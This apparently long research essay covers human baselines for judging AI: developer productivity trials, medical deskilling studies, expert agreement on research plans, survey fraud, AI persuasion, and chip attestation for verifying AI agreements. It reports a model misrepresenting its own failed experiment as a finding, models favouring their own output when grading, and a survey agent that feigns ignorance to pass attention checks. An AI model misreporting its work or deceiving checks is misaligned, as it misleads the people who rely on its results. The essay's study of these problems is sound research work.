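The research organization METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers, who earned $150 an hour, listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

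Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

These numbers are a poor guide to today's AI. Even in 2025, they applied to people who knew a big, mature project very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The gap between what the developers felt and what their own time records showed is still a reason not to replace the comparison group with a questionnaire.

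In August 2025 METR started a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks for $50 an hour. The raw results suggest that AI saved the original developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

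Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 1 hour each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

The lower pay probably drove some people away too, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason. One developer also finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

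METR is considering several new designs. It could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more might refuse to take part. It could also run shorter, more intense experiments and pay more. Higher pay seems affordable, because tasks in the first trial took two hours on average, which put the developers' total pay at roughly $74,000, and a government or a large AI company could offer several times as much.

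Surveys take even less effort. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. They estimated that it had multiplied the value by 1.3 as of March 2025, although developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI around then. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the survey asked different people and measured value rather than speed. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

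### Secret use

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured how many people use AI when they aren't supposed to. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer a boss's email about a business problem, gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant, and told everyone not to use outside help. In the group without the assistant, 31% left the page during the task anyway.

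The researchers' software saved each answer once a minute. In the answers of people who had left the page, the researchers looked for direct signs of chatbot use, such as emojis or pieces of a chat, and for sudden increases in length. They found direct signs for 6% of the group without the assistant and suspicious increases for another 7%. This method would miss someone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in, and it might wrongly flag someone who had drafted the email in another program.

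Secret use dilutes the result, and so do people who ignore the AI they are given. If a share $u_1$ of the AI group and a share $u_0$ of the other group use AI, then roughly

$$\text{measured effect} = (u_1 - u_0) \times \text{effect of using AI}.$$

Among less educated participants, 81% of the group given the AI assistant used it, and 11% of the group without it apparently used AI secretly, a difference of 70 percentage points. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations, which implies that using AI raised them by about $1.24 / 0.70 \approx 1.8$ standard deviations. This assumes that the secret users' chatbots helped as much as the official assistant, and that access alone made no difference. Researchers can make this correction only if they know how many people cheated.

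Even honest participants may still use some AI. METR's first trial allowed search engines in the "no AI" condition, and some search engines use AI in the background. Screen recordings also showed forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 cases.

### Do doctors get worse at finding growths without AI?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the large bowel with a camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that detects possible growths during the procedure, and from then on the date of a procedure determined whether the doctor had AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a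 growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so other changes that winter could explain the drop. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. Other differences between the patients may have lowered it. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to a procedure without AI. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. If they hurried whenever the AI was off, they had lost patience rather than skill, and a reminder might fix that. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

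If the drop is real, it also affects trials of the AI. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. AI then seems to add 7.6 percentage points compared with the later Polish rate, but only 1.6 compared with the rate before the doctors had AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

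| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from before to after. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. In Norway, the confidence interval for experienced doctors ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a drop as large as Poland's is unlikely there, although the two studies counted different things.

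Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured them, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary.

A three-year Japanese study also found that detection without AI did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a comment on that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI. It suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths. Unrecorded differences between patients may also explain the gap, but a baseline that contains only the overall detection rate could not reveal such a problem.

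### Students, trainees and the limits of assisted scores

Experiments on learning with AI have found mixed effects on people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews many of them. In one with about a thousand high school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another experiment, access to an assistant improved people's later performance without it. Cruces and colleagues found that people who had used an assistant did no worse once it was removed. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practiced with AI guidance also kept their advantage when they sutured without it.

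People's scores with AI are a poor guide to what they can do alone. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles and found that predictions based on assisted scores overestimated how well those who had asked for AI help would do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between assisted and unassisted scores among 97 people, so those who did better with AI tended to do somewhat worse alone. This may be because weaker participants relied more on the AI.

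Few medical trials test how well people work without AI after they have used it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomized trials, reports that every trial measured trainees while the AI was on and none tested them later without it.

### A baseline that Swedish radiologists set in time

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this method or to one in which AI was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and to help them read it, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues,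 gave the final results in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

To calculate these percentages, the researchers also had to know how many cancers the radiologists had missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the rates per 1,000 women, from which

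$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 74\%,$$

which matches the published figures apart from rounding. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths, so it doesn't show that the extra detections save lives.

This baseline would be hard to repeat. Swedish women usually go for screening every 18 to 24 months, so a hospital that began a new comparison in 2027 would have to wait until about 2029 to count the missed cancers. By then its radiologists might have worked with AI for years. It is also harder to justify giving women the old method now that the trial has produced evidence that it misses more cancers.

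The 73.8% figure is hard to reuse by itself because it describes particular women, machines and radiologists. An AI that finds 85% of cancers in another country in 2030 may just have been given easier images. If the Swedish hospitals keep the images, each radiologist's original decision and the later diagnoses, researchers can test any future AI on the same images, as long as its developer hasn't trained it on them.

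### What a reusable baseline has to record

Most published human baselines leave out basic details of how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests in which AI answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and 28 more gave one without saying how many people it came from. Only one stated a time limit for human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

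These details can decide whether a model counts as better than people. Kang and colleagues gave people 960 questions from ten tests under different conditions. People got 66.9% right when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. An 80-millisecond glimpse is an unreasonable standard for human ability, but smaller changes in the conditions also affected scores. With unlimited time, people scored 5 percentage points higher when they saw the question before the picture instead of after it.

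A baseline that researchers can still use in ten years should include at least the following:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and their experience | AI may help newcomers to a project more than the veterans in METR's first trial |
| How researchers chose the people and tasks, and who refused | In METR's second trial, the missing tasks were the ones AI would have helped with most |
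| Time allowed and time taken | People who can look at a picture for longer answer more accurately |
| Permitted tools, and how researchers checked for others | Some people use AI secretly, and some search engines contain it |
| Pay | Low pay can drive away people who dislike working without AI |
| Every question and raw answer | Later researchers can regrade the answers if the answer key turns out to be wrong |

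The researchers should also timestamp the file, because by 2035 a reader might wonder whether an AI wrote the answers.

Missing details can affect safety decisions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, gives the example of a quiz on fixing problems in a laboratory. Science undergraduates score 60%, so a developer takes a lower score as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. If the students had secretly used chatbots and scored 75%, a model that scored 70% would wrongly look safe. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with the standard and found that the reports gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

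### Does it matter what people can do alone?

For a company deciding whether to upgrade its AI model, the right comparison is between people using the new model and people using the old one. If everyone will soon work with AI, this may also be the useful comparison more generally, just as it makes sense to test accountants with spreadsheets.

Researchers could estimate AI's total effect by multiplying the results of such comparisons. If people work 1.3 times as fast with a 2024 model as without AI, and 1.5 times as fast with a 2026 model as with the 2024 one, they work about twice as fast with the 2026 model as without AI. But the first comparison still requires people who work without AI, and the error grows with each comparison added. If each has an independent error of about 10%, multiplying four gives an error of about 20%. The tasks also change as people attempt things they wouldn't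 have tried before.

Comparing each model only with the last one is riskier when judging whether AI has become dangerous. If five models in a row each raise novices' chance of making something harmful by 15%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they double the chance, since $1.15^5 \approx 2$. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many of the thresholds people use to judge AI's abilities are unclear about whether people in the human baseline can use AI. Thresholds should make this clear, and the baseline for judging danger should be people working without AI.

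Unaided skill also matters when the AI is down or wrong. Sánchez describes small or non-randomized studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A test without AI doesn't fully measure the ability to resist bad advice, so a hospital should also test people on old images with some wrong AI suggestions mixed in.

Hospitals can run either of these tests in any year. A hospital can turn off its AI for a week to find out whether its doctors could manage an outage. But to find out whether AI has made them worse, it needs a measurement from before they started using it. Some hospitals can still take one. Zhou wrote in 2025 that her institution, Stanford, had tried AI in colonoscopy for three months, seen no significant benefit and stopped using it.

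## Human judgment and opinion as the standard

The Swedish researchers learned from later diagnoses which cancers the radiologists had missed. There is no similar check on whether a research plan is worth a year of work, or how much privacy people should give up for safety. The only available standard is what people think, which researchers use in two ways. A company that asks ten scientists to grade research plans wants their judgment, which can be wrong if they misread a plan. A pollster who asks 2,000 people how the government should regulate AI wants their opinion, and an unusual opinion isn't a mistake.

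Researchers usually collect judgments by asking a few experts to apply a scoring guide, then check whether other experts agree. They collect opinions by asking many people the same questions, and worry most about whether the sample resembles the population. AI can spoil both by answering in people's place. It can also change what people think before anyone asks them, which is harder to notice because their answers are sincere.

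### How often experts agree about research plans

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge plans for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 plans for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the plans from 1 to 5, with four researchers per plan. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

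The test consists of 92 pairs of plans. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one plan at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick the plan that this researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

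With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank models with similar scores. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose plans answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both plans answered the same question, and models gave too much credit to the plan that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore be easy to close, but the scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol suggest that the gap won't close just because models get better at other things.

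The 77% also overstates how well the humans do, because the test includes only clear cases. When researchers compared plans for the same question, they agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion and 49% afterward. Discussion raised agreement only when the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%.

### A perfect judge would not get full marks

Suppose that one plan in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability $q$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

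$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

| Which judgments | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each expert |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the test | 77% | 87% |

A model that always picked the better plan would match the expert only when the expert was right, so it would score 87%. An ordinary expert and a perfect judge are only 10 points apart on this test, about the same as the margin of error. A model that scored 95% would have to reproduce some of the experts' mistakes. This could happen by accident if developers train models to do well on such tests. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often relied on crude rules about things like which techniques a particular researcher liked.

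The calculation probably overstates the experts' accuracy, because their mistakes aren't independent. All ten came from two organizations in one small field, and if they share a mistaken belief, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

Some pairs may also have no better plan. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. About 37% came from misreading, unclear wording or not knowing earlier work, which more time and better writing would mostly fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and experiments could settle some of those. But 21% arose because researchers weighted a plan's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Those disagreements are closer to differences of opinion than mistakes, and no expert can settle them for everyone else.

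Giving researchers more time for each plan would be affordable. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent about 10 minutes on each plan, too little for a considered view. At that rate, the exercise took about 90 hours. An hour per plan would take 540 hours and cost $81,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its first group of developers.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing AI proposals with what scientists later did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature in four research areas as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success. The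 proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that they weren't good ideas scientists had missed.

This standard will become less reliable, though. Scientists increasingly ask AI what to work on, so by 2030 a model might match the literature because it helped to choose the topics. AI could also influence expert ratings. If models and experts agree more in 2030 than in 2026, either the models have improved or the experts have come to share the models' preferences. Someone who has kept the 2026 plans and ratings can ask new experts to rate the same plans and measure how much human taste has changed.

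### Models as graders of their own work

Expert time is scarce, so companies have a strong incentive to let AI do the grading. But models have tended to favor AI-written text since at least GPT-3.5. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between products or academic papers, some described by people and some by AI, and the models consistently tended to pick the ones described by AI. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that such results are hard to interpret, because the AI text may be better, or the model may favor a certain style and therefore also write in it.

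Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found that models preferred their own output to better human work (Hong, 2026). Epoch gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of that standard. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard on any task.

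Epoch's staff decided which work was better, and they may favor their own style too. But a blank answer caused by a bad setting is a mistake regardless of style, and a model that misses such a mistake in its own experiment would be a poor choice to grade that experiment.

The bias seems to matter less where a program can check the work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts that broke an instruction, then offered each model a correction that a program had confirmed. The models showed little or no special resistance to corrections of their own writing. AI grading is therefore least trustworthy where no program can check the work, which is also where people most need it.

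### Who is answering the survey?

People paid to grade or answer questions also have a reason to let AI do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarize research abstracts. From keystrokes and a detector of AI text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. The share fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

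Summarizing is an unusually tempting task to hand over to AI, but people also use AI to answer questions about themselves. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of survey participants on an online research platform admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions. It also found that AI answers were more alike and more positive than human answers from three studies done before ChatGPT, especially about social groups. A researcher who didn't notice that participants had used AI could conclude that prejudice had fallen.

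An AI agent can also take the whole survey with no person involved. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It solved logic puzzles, followed instructions, and got past questions that AI can answer and most people can't by pretending not to know. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few were needed because the margins were small. A 2-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is a lead of 30 people, so 31 fake answers for the opponent would reverse it for $1.55.

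Westwood showed that agents could do this but did not show that they already do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and two later papers overstate the threat and mix up different risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected theirs, and one of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also with Prolific employees among its authors, that found little sign of such agents so far. An outside researcher called the study rigorous but added that organized fraud by people is a broader problem.

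That problem is older than ChatGPT. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who took surveys for money, and that some people bought and sold worker accounts on Facebook. Online surveys from before 2022 may therefore be unreliable even though they contain no chatbot answers.

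Checking identity documents or mailing invitations to randomly chosen addresses stops one person from enrolling a thousand agents, but it doesn't stop a real person from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Disabling paste makes that less convenient, and having an interviewer in the same room prevents most of it but costs much more. *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), by Verasight, a company that sells surveys, argues that the problem is solvable. It also explains that even a few agents matter because they answer differently from people, which biases the results rather than just adding noise.

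### How much AI changes people's minds

Even a perfectly secure survey can't remove AI's influence on what people sincerely believe. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, one conversation moved belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues, and the most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

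Views of candidates can be harder to change. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

People in these experiments knew they were in a debate, but a writing assistant can influence people who don't notice its bias. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write about topics such as the death penalty, some with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Afterward, the views of people who had used the assistant were closer to its position. Most hadn't noticed that it was biased, and warning them didn't prevent the effect. Reading the same arguments as a plain list changed people's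 views less.

Each of these experiments lasted minutes, while people may use the same assistant every day for years. Small effects in one direction could add up to a total much larger than any of these numbers. The total could also be smaller, because effects fade and people hear opposing views from friends, newspapers and other AIs. To settle this, an experiment would have to keep some people away from AI for years. METR's trouble finding developers who would avoid AI for half their tasks suggests this would be hard.

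### Using a record of values to detect manipulation

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that AI could corrupt human values even while trying to help. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Dai expects people's values to fail in the same way when AI gives them new powers and choices faster than their moral thinking can develop. An AI that searches for what people like most might find things that exploit flaws in their values, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai's second problem is that some people will use their AIs to deliberately change other people's values.

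People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were, so a whole society's values could drift without its members noticing. A dated record of what people valued before AI had much influence on them could help reveal that drift.

Suppose that in 2030 52% of people who use chatbot A support a certain policy, compared with 44% of people who use chatbot B. A researcher who has only these numbers can't tell whether A persuaded its users or attracted people who already agreed. If a survey of the same people in 2026 found 40% support among future users of A and 41% among future users of B, the researcher can calculate

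$$(52 - 40) - (44 - 41) = 9 \text{ points.}$$

Both groups lived through the same elections and read much of the same news, so the extra 9 points are a reason to look closely at A. They aren't proof, because the two groups' opinions might have diverged anyway. The method also fails if every chatbot pushes opinion in the same direction, since there would be no group to compare with. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

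Values also change for good reasons. According to Gallup, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An alarm that treated any large change as manipulation would have gone off throughout those decades. A record can show how much people's views changed and when, but not whether they were right to change them.

A record of human opinion would be more useful if it included how people change their minds. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer questions, discuss the topic for a few days with balanced briefings and access to experts, and then answer again. If discussion without AI usually moved people toward one view in 2026, and chatbots later move people the other way, that is more suspicious than a change in the same direction. It still isn't conclusive, because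 the chatbots may have access to better evidence than the briefings did.

Old surveys are also biased. Gallup's early polls, for example, included too few women and Black Americans, because they tried to represent people who voted. Bias matters less for detecting change. If a survey always overstates support by 5 points, the error cancels out when a researcher subtracts one year's result from another's, but not when the method changes. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, moved from mostly in-person interviews to mostly online ones in 2021 because of the pandemic. People may admit things online that they would hide from an interviewer, so some apparent changes around that year may not be real.

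Whether a record of people's values entrenches old errors depends on how it is used. An archive that only historians read can't slow moral progress, but progress could slow if a company trained its chatbot to express the average values of 2026 and a billion people took advice from it. A chatbot with the average American values of 1958 would have discouraged people from marrying across racial lines. Dai's own *Morality is Scary* (2021) adds a reason for caution, arguing that many people's moral views come more from competition for status than from careful thought. A record of values from before AI is therefore better used as a point of comparison than as a target.

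### What long-running surveys already supply

Much of the record of public opinion already exists, so finding out roughly what Swedes thought about divorce in 2018, for example, doesn't require a new archive. The World Values Survey has asked about family, religion, work and politics since 1981, and it interviewed people in dozens of countries between 2017 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The European Social Survey has run every two years since 2002, mostly in people's homes, although it is now moving to online and paper questionnaires.

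Most of these surveys question different people each time, so they can show that support for a policy rose by 10 points but not who changed their mind. Panel studies such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, which has returned to the same households since 1984, can show who did. To calculate the 9 points in the example, a panel would also have to ask which chatbot people use and how often.

Multiple-choice questions also don't capture people's reasons. Someone who opposes the death penalty because courts make mistakes might reasonably change her mind if courts became much more accurate, while someone who opposes all killing would not. Existing panels could record and keep interviews in which a few hundred members explain their views aloud. That would be far cheaper than starting a new survey, and more urgent than repeating the multiple-choice questions, because the panels already have answers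 such as "oppose" from 2018 but usually not the reasons for them.

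## Chips and cameras that vouch for themselves

An interviewer can see in person whether a survey participant is using a chatbot, but nobody can watch what millions of AI chips are computing or stand next to every photographer. Attestation replaces the observer with a report that the device signs using a secret key. People can rely on the report only if the device's owner can't get at the key.

### How a chip proves what software it loaded

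Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a rented AI server, and first wants to know that the server has loaded only software the hospital approves of. In a typical design, this takes five steps:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small program built permanently into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on. Each hash is called a measurement.
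3. The chip mixes each measurement into a running record.
4. The hospital sends the server a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the record. Because the number is new, the server's owner can't reuse a report from an earlier day.
5. The hospital checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the record with the one that the approved software should produce.

If $m$ is the newest measurement, the chip updates the record by calculating

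$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the owner replaces the second piece of software with a version that copies patient records. Its measurement goes into the record before it starts to run, so it can't keep itself out. It could add a made-up measurement afterward to bring the record back to the approved value, but that would require an input whose hash matches a value fixed in advance, which nobody can feasibly find.

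*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how someone can check one of Nvidia's Hopper chips. They follow a chain of certificates from the chip's identity key, ask an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and get the approved values from another Nvidia service. With the newer Blackwell chips, a customer checks one report from the server's Intel processor and another from the Nvidia chip, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

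The hospital no longer has to take the server owner's word, but it has to trust several others:

| Step | What the hospital has to trust |
|---|---|
| Putting the key in the chip | The manufacturer built the chip as designed and kept no copy of the key |
| Measuring the software | The permanent startup program is honest, since nothing measures it |
| Signing the report | Nobody has extracted the key or broken the signature scheme |
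| Checking the certificate | The manufacturer certifies only real chips and quickly revokes compromised ones |
| Comparing the record | Whoever approved the software was right to |

The report also covers only what the server loaded at launch. If an intruder uses a bug in the approved software to take over the server an hour later, the report stays the same.

### What the owner of a chip can do to it

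In 2025 several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat important protections in current processors. The best-known attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, needed equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. The TEE.fail team extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines and signed false reports that passed the official checks. They could also make work appear to be running under an Nvidia chip's protection when it wasn't.

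Intel and AMD replied that these features aren't designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. That answer is reasonable for the hospital if it mainly fears hackers and its cloud provider guards the building. It is little use to a government that wants to check another government's chips, because the government being checked owns the building. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) has a similar gap. It describes a way to rent computers from strangers without trusting them, but it excludes leaks that the manufacturers don't promise to prevent.

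If each chip has its own key, stealing one key doesn't expose the other chips, and a verifier who keeps a list of keys would notice a thousand servers signing with the same one. But an owner with a thousand servers could extract the key from each of them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the track record of such hardware "mixed at best." It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security features. But it also notes progress on iPhones, where public methods for bypassing the startup checks were common in the early 2010s and now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

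### Where is the chip?

The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers try to get around these limits. The agency that enforces the rules has so few resources that stopping smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Nvidia's attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A server in a known place can find out roughly by sending the chip a random number and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ satisfies

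$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometers away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that somebody has demonstrated location checks based on delay with Nvidia H100s. The method still depends on the secret key, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a copy on a laptop in Singapore and ship the chip to Shenzhen.

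The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips. The original text gave the government 180 days to require location verification, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and gives officials a choice of methods. These include inspections, timed signals and "company attestations," which are a company's own statements and involve no cryptography.

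The bill is not yet law. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills expected to go into the Senate's annual defense bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), negotiations were still going on in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the H100 demonstration makes it plausible.

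Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so owners could move evidence before the auditors arrive. The difference is large. If an owner has swapped or tampered with 1% of its chips, the chance that an inspector who examines 300 random chips misses all of them is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%,$$

whether the owner has 30,000 chips or a million. An owner who knows in advance which chips the inspector will examine can make sure that all 300 are fine.

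### What is the chip running?

An international agreement might also limit what people do with their chips, for instance by requiring safety tests before a large model's release. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes signed measurements of a job's size or running time, which would reveal less about the model.

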